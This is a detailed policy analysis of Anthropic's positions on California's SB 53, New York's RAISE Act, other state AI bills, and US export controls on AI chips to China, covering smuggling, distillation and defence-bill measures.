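Anthropic's outline would probably have covered more companies in full than SB 53, which Anthropic later endorsed. The outline suggested, as examples, a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. SB 53 counts only revenue, so a heavily funded laboratory with no product to sell could spend billions on a model and still have only the light duties of a smaller developer. Anthropic's suggestion fits the danger better, because a model's abilities depend on spending rather than revenue.

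### What legislators dropped

Legislators narrowed SB 53 before its final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, most of which weakened the bill:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
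- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to the legislature every year.
- Several kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which leaves out hired testers and auditors.
- Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential.
- Cities and counties may no longer regulate frontier models themselves.

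The committee said legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for which. The requests most likely came from the business groups that opposed the bill. Three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked Wiener for improving the bill and then asked for further changes, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They still considered $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

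Anthropic's influence is harder to establish. Amodei said in October that the company had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller firms, so it is partly responsible for the idea of a revenue threshold, though the example it gave in July was $100 million. The whistleblower rules leave out contractors, which matches Anthropic's earlier request about SB 1047. But removing the power to update definitions and simplifying the disclosure requirements both went against what Anthropic said it wanted. On this evidence, the company influenced the bill's general shape, and the trade groups probably obtained most of the late concessions.

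SB 53 also gave Anthropic several things it had failed to get from SB 1047. Developers have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, cloud companies do not have to check their customers, and no new board oversees frontier models. Penalties apply mainly to developers that have no plan, break their plan or make false statements, as Anthropic had suggested in July 2024. But Anthropic had paired this light enforcement with liability after a catastrophe, the central incentive in its argument, and SB 53 contains no such rule. Victims could still sue under ordinary law.

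### The endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the narrowed text appeared. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

Anthropic supported SB 53 mainly because competition could weaken voluntary safety practices. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies similar to Anthropic's, but as models became more powerful, a company might cut its safety and disclosure work to save time or money, putting pressure on others to follow. A legal requirement would reduce that temptation. Anthropic also contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

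Anthropic endorsed a law it largely obeyed already, and the company itself said the bill would formalise existing practice. The endorsement still had some disadvantages for Anthropic, since the law exposed it to fines for breaking promises that had previously been voluntary, and supporting the bill separated it from the trade groups that opposed it. But the strength of the competition argument depends on how demanding companies' frameworks are, because the law stops a competitor from hiding its safety policy but not from writing an undemanding one.

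Anthropic said that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Legislators had just taken that power to update the rules away from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits, although the expert report had emphasised independent evaluation.

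The trade groups used the same report against the bill, quoting its warning about thresholds based on a developer's size and arguing that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from small companies. Much of the industry had told legislators the year before that SB 1047 would hurt small developers, which made it awkward to complain that SB 53 spared them. The criticism still has some substance, because only companies above the $500 million threshold have to publish a safety framework. SB 53 addresses it only in part, by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk.

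The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two weeks later David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). On 19 December Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

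### Clark's objections to the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, sponsored by Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly, was stricter than SB 53 when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to write and publish a safety plan, keep records of their tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. It barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce this ban, so the bill included a form of model blocking that SB 53 lacks.

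Technology groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress said it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, was among the backers of a group planning to spend more than $100,000 against this and other AI bills in the state.

Clark wrote in a series of posts on X that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns, but he did not call for a veto. He objected that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply, and that a developer might have no chance to correct a flaw in its safety plan before the state took action. He called the definition of a safety incident "extremely broad/unclear" and said that with only 72 hours to report, companies would send in too many trivial reports. He also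 wrote that "multi-million dollar fines could be imposed for minor, technical violations", which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

Bores replied that the posts were partly misleading and inflammatory. He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models, a very small group with ample resources. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that an AI developer's first report could be short. Bores also opposed guaranteeing developers a chance to correct violations. He said this would make enforcement by the attorney general effectively toothless and possibly uneven, which seemed to him a bad idea given the high stakes.

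### Whether Clark misdescribed the bill

Some people in the AI safety community accused Clark of more than exaggeration. The forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post on Anthropic's conduct that described his claim about small companies as clearly false. The post treated the claim as part of a pattern in which Anthropic weakens regulation in private while praising it in public. The bill's text supports the charge about small companies better than the other criticisms of Clark's posts.

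The bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had "spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on training such models. Only large developers had duties under the bill, so only they could be fined. The bill did not cover start-ups that built applications on Claude or ChatGPT or trained modest models.

Two provisions complicate this slightly. One counted a model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The $100 million total still applied, so a company making distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to qualify as a large developer. The other provision said that anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model became its large developer. A small company could in theory have come under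 the law this way, but few small companies can afford a model that cost more than $100 million to train.

The most charitable reading is that Clark meant companies smaller than Google or OpenAI. A $10 million fine would have hurt a young laboratory that might have spent $150 million on computing and had almost no revenue. SB 53's revenue threshold gives such a company lighter duties, while the New York bill did not. But Clark's posts did not mention the $100 million threshold, and he made the remark while lobbyists were telling the governor that the bill would drive out start-ups, so many readers would have understood him to be saying the same thing. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei defended Anthropic in August 2026 by noting that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training.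 The June version of the RAISE Act exempted companies with low spending on training.

Clark was half right about the fines. The bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, with no lower cap for paperwork errors. But he left out that it also required the amount to be "determined based on severity of the violation". A multi-million-dollar fine for a trivial mistake was possible, but it would have been hard to defend in court.

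His other objections were stronger. The bill gave developers no right to correct a violation before the attorney general sued. Its list of safety incidents included any "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and any case of a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Taken alone, those phrases could describe a stolen password or an AI agent taking an unexpected step. The bill also required an incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have ruled out most such cases, but a cautious company with three days to decide might well have reported them.

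Anthropic later accepted some of the features that Clark criticised. Three months after his posts, it endorsed SB 53, which also does not guarantee developers time to correct violations. The size of the fines and the breadth of the duties seem to have mattered more to the company than the lack of a grace period.

### The law New York ended up with

After industry lobbying, Hochul proposed changes to scale the bill back. In December she agreed to sign the original June text, and legislators agreed to amend it the following year, according to the news report *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The sponsors announced the signing on 19 December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the June text with one that follows SB 53 closely, in many places word for word.

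| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | As in SB 53 |
| Threshold for harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
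| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No |

The amended act remains stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. The sponsors emphasised its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and charges developers for its costs (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office every two years and may not operate a frontier model in New York without one. They must also describe their safety practices "in detail".

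The amendments met most of Clark's objections. The new definition of an incident matches California's, which makes the 72-hour deadline less of a burden because few events will qualify. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul had asked for the deadline to run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under the final text, it also runs from when the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by putting off that determination.

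Heck, then head of external affairs, told the New York Times that two of the largest states had now enacted transparency laws, and that this should encourage Congress to build on them. Her comment was consistent with Clark's posts, in which he had said that state laws should stick to transparency and that a single national rule would be better. But the law she welcomed no longer contained the ban on dangerous releases. Critics who wanted that ban had good reason to see the outcome as a loss, even though the law still gave New York an office with power to make rules, which California lacks.

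### State bills in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic welcomed Illinois's SB 315, which was stricter than SB 53 in requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers. California had planned to require such audits in 2030 but abandoned the plan. In 2024, Amodei had worried that auditors might turn a state agency's guidance into binding rules. That is less likely in Illinois, where developers write their own frameworks and the auditors check compliance.

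Supporting annual audits is a bigger concession than supporting disclosure, because a company that already publishes its safety policy gives up little when the law requires it. An auditor may find that the company broke the policy. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the problem Clark and Hadfield had described in the credit rating industry.

Two California bills deal with the people who would do this checking. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make it harder for a careless auditor to move from one client to the next unnoticed, but it would not change who pays auditors. SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have created an optional certification scheme and given certified developers some protection in court.

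Judging by its earlier statements, Anthropic has reason to like parts of both California bills. Clark helped develop the theory of private regulators under public control, and Amodei mentioned the idea favourably in his August 2024 letter. The legal protection in SB 813 is harder to reconcile with the company's record. Anthropic opposed Illinois's SB 3444 because it would have shielded developers from liability. SB 813 did require developers to be certified before they received protection, but Anthropic had argued in 2024 that safety plans would be effective because of the threat of liability. These arguments do not commit the company to the text of either bill.

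The state laws may not last. In June 2026 the advocacy group Demand Progress was campaigning against a federal draft that supporters presented mainly as a way to move the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to the national level. Its *AI Preemption* (2026) argued that companies would use the draft against many other state laws, including those on civil rights, child safety and consumer fraud, by claiming that those laws regulate the development of AI. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case rather than spend years in court. Judges might interpret "development" more narrowly than the group feared, but the states would still have to pay for the lawsuits that settled the question.

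## Export controls on AI chips, 2025 and 2026

State laws on frontier models have little effect on Chinese developers, so Anthropic has looked to export controls to limit what they can build. It has asked for stricter controls than either the Biden or the Trump administration put in place. This has put it in conflict with Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, including some that Anthropic uses.

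### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and for which countries and buyers. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes the scores comparable. Under a rule of October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. A lower band generally starts at 2,400. The rule also covers chips that score 1,600 or more if they have at least 3.2 points per square millimetre of silicon, which stops a manufacturer from replacing one large chip with several small, powerful ones.

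Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market to stay just under these limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), 32 points below the lower band. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so it has about 2.9 points per square millimetre, also just below the limit. The H200, which Nvidia built for customers elsewhere, performs about 990 trillion such operations per second. It scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so Nvidia cannot sell it to China without a licence.

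The score measures a chip's arithmetic speed but does not account for its memory. When a model answers a question, which engineers call inference, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the H20 has very fast memory. In written answers to Congress in September 2025, Clark cited an estimate by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the H20 was about 20% faster at inference than the H100, an older Nvidia chip with the same score as the H200. The H20 could therefore outperform the H100 at inference, which newer reasoning models do a great deal of, despite having 15% of its score.

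BIS can also require a licence by writing privately to a single company. It sent Nvidia such a letter about the H20 chip in April 2025, before the administration agreed that summer to grant licences. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about the company's Fable 5 model, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names buyers it distrusts. Selling controlled goods to a listed company requires a licence, wherever the company is based.

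American rules also apply to some foreign products that contain American components or depend on American software. This matters most for the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML produces extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so controls on chipmaking equipment depend partly on allies.

### Smuggling and rented computers

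Chinese companies can also get chips illegally. Clark cited a $390 million scheme, run from Singapore, to transfer servers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic's post *Securing America's compute advantage* (30 April 2025) described smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed such stories as "tall tales".

Nvidia's position has since changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said that Nvidia had never knowingly broken the rules. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to The Korea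 Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled the chips to China, but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Renting restricted chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them into China. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips lawfully, and a Chinese developer could train a model on them over the internet. The Commerce Department did not address this until November 2026. Its new rule requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has.

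### Anthropic's submission on the diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies in tier 1, some limits on most other countries in tier 2, and strict controls on adversaries in tier 3. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States.

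Microsoft said the rule went further than necessary. Amodei himself had called it a "less immediate concern to me because it's farther up in the supply chain", according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. By the end of April, however, Anthropic was defending the rule and asking the Commerce Department for three changes:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips, through agreements between governments that prevent smuggling.
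- The limit below which buyers in tier 2 needed no licence should be lower.
- BIS should have more money for enforcement.

The limit was equivalent to 1,700 H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million. Ten shell companies that each ordered 1,600 could together have acquired 16,000 chips, worth about $375 million, without BIS reviewing any purchase. A lower limit would have made this harder but also meant more paperwork for universities and ordinary businesses.

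Anthropic argued that computing power doubles every two years, so a country stuck with old chips falls further behind each year and could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. At that rate, a fourfold gap takes four years to develop and a tenfold gap takes almost seven. The estimate is therefore right only if the restricted country starts well behind or newer chips improve faster than Anthropic assumed.

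Despite the submission, the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, which was due to take effect two days later. The request for enforcement money was more successful, as a House committee later proposed $303 million for BIS, matching the president's budget request.

### Clark's evidence about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025 because it performed well and seemed very cheap. Some commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of building a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was on the same curve, according to ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Companies were spending more than the savings on stronger models. On that view, a good cheap model does not make chips less important, because whoever can afford the most computing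 will still have the most capable model.

Clark told a House committee on 25 June 2025 that Anthropic had tested R1 and its May update with some of the tests it uses on its own models, and judged both to be about six months behind the American frontier at release (Clark 2025, in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). In a test of speeding up another AI model's training, the updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer. On a set of tasks about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80.

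The Chinese model R1 beat Anthropic's latest models on the hardest questions from one biological weapons evaluation. It also refused 4 of 24 questions that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. The Claude models still answered about half of them, which weakens the contrast Clark wanted to draw. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because Anthropic keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train for them. Clark proposed that the government run its own tests.

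In his written answers in September, Clark said that DeepSeek's R1 had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it reported training on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits before the government tightened them in October 2023. This supports Clark's case against the H20, another chip that Nvidia weakened for China. He added that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, and that DeepSeek had reportedly delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

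### Chhabra before the Senate

On 2 December 2025 Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee on East Asia. He argued that a country needs energy, talent and computing power to build frontier models, and that China is strong in the first two but lags badly in chips. China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), he said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that chips designed by American companies were produced in quantities probably a hundred times greater. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

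He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for not acting in a way that was "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain the American lead. He said its agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had come too late and done too little to stop Chinese firms from stockpiling equipment. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council during those negotiations, so his criticism partly applied to his own work. He had made a milder version of the point in a September interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, when he said that anyone in his old job would of course wish to have done more, faster.

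The criticism was useful to Anthropic, which White House officials had accused of partisanship that autumn. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* put Biden's "shortcomings" in its headline, and Chhabra also praised the first Trump administration for restricting Huawei and persuading the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines. But his criticism of Biden's controls was an argument for tightening them, because he faulted them for being too slow and too weak.

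Chhabra told the senators that the administration, which had refused to let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, should also block sales of the slightly older H200 to China. He wanted allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including spare parts and servicing. He said Congress should consider barring Chinese companies from renting restricted chips or using frontier American models through foreign subsidiaries. He also wanted the United States and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, starting with tests before release and published results.

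### From chips to safety

Anthropic in its testimony and Amodei in his essays argue that export controls keep the United States ahead in AI by limiting China's computing power, which largely determines who builds the most capable models. They say a country that is ahead can take more time over safety, because a delay of a few months will not let a less careful rival overtake it.

The best evidence that computing power matters comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has said that access to advanced chips is his company's main constraint. He had little reason to advertise this weakness. But he was speaking for one company, and a shortage of chips can also push engineers to find methods that need fewer of them.

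Chhabra said the controls should be judged by where China would be without them. That test is reasonable, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The reported trouble with Huawei's chips supports his case. So do companies' orders for $16 billion worth of American-designed chips, which suggest that China cannot easily replace them.

The safety argument for export controls became prominent only in 2026. Chhabra's testimony was mostly about military power and democratic values, and Clark told the House that America could manage the risk of AI accidents at home but not in China. In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei argued that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible so that they could slow down safely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took a similar view in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), which proposes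 extending the lead to gain time and negotiating leverage. The institute's staff were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed the drawbacks.

However, a lead over China does not by itself make American companies slow down. Amodei has acknowledged that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so each faces a domestic rival long before a Chinese one catches up. Export controls can make a slowdown less risky for the country, but only an agreement or a law would make the companies slow down together.

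Controls might also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the controls have not ruled out modest cooperation. An agreement to slow development would require much more from China, which could reasonably see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

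### The case for selling chips

On 8 December 2025, six days after Chhabra testified, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. He said this would protect national security and American jobs, and he kept the ban on the stronger Blackwell chips.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that July that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run easily on Huawei's, so Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia do not help improve Huawei's tools. Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed. He said that Nvidia had lost about half of the Chinese market because of them, and that they had given Chinese chipmakers the determination and government support to develop faster. Some China researchers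 share his concern about self-reliance. A ban guarantees Huawei customers at home, whose money pays for better chips that Huawei can then sell abroad. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Chhabra accepts part of this. He told ChinaTalk there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from building its own chip industry. But he thought Beijing had decided on self-reliance when the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and that nothing the United States sold now would change that. He said China usually bought a technology until it could make it, then pushed out the foreign supplier. He also doubted that software would tie China to Nvidia for long, because Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips, and if a company could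 switch for commercial reasons, a determined state probably could too.

The outcome of the H200 licences mostly supports him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. That is more than four times Huawei's output for 2025, which a Commerce official had estimated at no more than 200,000 AI chips. Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and NDTV reported in September that Beijing was avoiding the H200 to develop its own industry. Its refusal shows that it is not addicted to the chips. Opponents of the controls can answer that years of restrictions taught China not to rely on American suppliers, and that the offer came too late.

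Both sides therefore expect China to make its own advanced chips eventually, and much of their disagreement is about how soon AI will become dangerous or decisive. Chhabra expected transformative systems within about three years. If he is right, China will be short of chips for the few years that matter most, and it makes sense to accept a stronger Huawei later. If powerful AI takes fifteen years, the shortage will end long before then, and the United States will have given up its influence over Chinese developers for little benefit.

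The controls also invite Chinese retaliation. China produces most of the world's rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and it agreed to keep supplying them in a 2025 trade truce with Trump. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully", and noted that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Anthropic's testimony treats such retaliation mainly as coercion to resist, and does not specify how much lost supply would be too much.

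### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, according to Shepard and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. NDTV reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had narrowed the gap with their American rivals, often at a fraction of the cost.

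At the end of November 2026, Amodei estimated that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Clark had put the lead at about six months in June 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, and a difference of a few months is hard to measure when models are strong at different things. Taken at face value, they mean that Chinese developers have kept pace for a year and a half but have not closed the gap.

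This does not settle whether the controls work. Supporters can argue that the gap would have closed without them, and that six months brings more progress in 2026 than it did in 2025, so the same gap in time may be a larger gap in ability. Sceptics can argue that Anthropic expected China to fall further behind each year, but it has not. Smuggled and rented chips, better Chinese engineering, or copying from American models could explain why. Anthropic considers copying a large part of the explanation.

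### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, which breaches Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service.

Distillation weakens the chip controls because a developer that copies another's model this way does not have to repeat all the expensive work behind it. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "freeload" on American investment and compensate for their lack of chips. He had explained in September 2025 that it is difficult to catch, especially when a customer sends many requests for apparently ordinary reasons.

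Anthropic tightened its own rules that month by barring any company majority-owned by firms headquartered in China or another restricted region. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule is easy to apply to a known subsidiary but much harder with someone who opens accounts under false names.

By July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said the government had evidence that Moonshot improperly used American models to build its latest one, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the prospect of sanctions. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. China rejects the claims and has threatened reprisals. As of mid-September, the administration had not sanctioned the companies it accused, apparently in part to protect the truce on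 rare earths.

If Anthropic is right about distillation, its claim that chips are the most important factor needs some qualification. A Chinese developer with too few chips could stay close to the frontier by learning from the models American companies release, and the faster those companies release strong models, the more it could learn. Restricting chips would then slow China less than Anthropic hopes unless the companies also control who uses their models.

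### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic loses little from controls on chip sales to China, because it does not sell there, and it stands to gain from them. Chinese developers compete with it on price. Nvidia can sell only as many chips as its suppliers manufacture, so every H200 that goes to Tencent may be one fewer for an American data centre. A law that barred all American developers from serving Chinese-owned companies would impose on OpenAI and Google a restriction Anthropic already follows, just as SB 53 made Anthropic's existing safety practices compulsory for its competitors.

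In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, openly accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble Chinese companies whose free models threatened its business. Amodei answered in a blog post that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which users can download and modify. He wanted strong chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed. Shepard and Eastland report that dozens of technology companies supported a letter defending open models, but that Anthropic had declined to sign it because it disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

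Some evidence counts against the view that Anthropic supports chip controls for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic gave up revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers in other countries, although the amount is not in its testimony. It has also argued against the interests of Nvidia, a major partner. Two weeks after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Chhabra told senators to block H200 exports. Amodei had been arguing for chip controls since his 2023 testimony, when Anthropic was small and no Chinese model was nearly as capable as Claude.

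None of this shows whether Anthropic is acting on its stated concerns about China or only wants weaker competitors, because either motive would lead to the same lobbying. The claims about chips are easier to check, since many come from government officials or Chinese executives. Claims about the size of the American lead and the scale of distillation rely more on Anthropic's own tests and records, so Congress has more reason to ask for independent evidence for them.

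### The chip measures in the defence bill

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 was mainly about legislation to govern the pace of AI development. In it, he also asked the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres. He wanted stronger measures against distillation, and protection for companies' secret methods and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also called on Congress to include three bills in the year-end defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

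Congress was already close to doing so. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. It would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. The politics changed in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. He has said he does not believe she was a spy. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said the affair was not the main question. She wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

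The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, approved the three measures the same day. He was the last leader whose consent they needed, according to Eastland's 4 December Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Measure | What it would do | What Anthropic had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | A block on H200-class chips too, and an end to remote access |
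| Match Act | Let officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls abroad if needed | Allied controls as strict as American ones, covering parts and servicing |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad | More enforcement and action against smuggling |

Anthropic would not get everything it wanted. The AI Overwatch Act's ban starts at the Blackwell, one generation above the H200, so the government could apparently still license H200s, which Chhabra had asked it to withhold. An earlier draft would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. Negotiators also softened the Match Act, under which companies such as ASML will need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this outright. None of the three measures deals mainly with distillation.

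Nvidia and others in the industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to install its software for locating chips. That makes it harder to argue that the Chip Security Act's requirements are impossible to meet.

Opposition to the Match Act came mostly from abroad. Beijing had objected in July that putting the three measures in the defence bill threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government and the European Union also opposed the bill. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the pro-Trump newsletter Amuse on X, argued that the president can already pressure allies and that a statute with fixed deadlines would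 leave him less to bargain with. In his first term, without any such law, the United States had persuaded the Dutch to let an export licence for an ASML machine lapse. Chhabra had told the Senate that this kind of diplomacy, which he later conducted himself, was too slow to prevent stockpiling.

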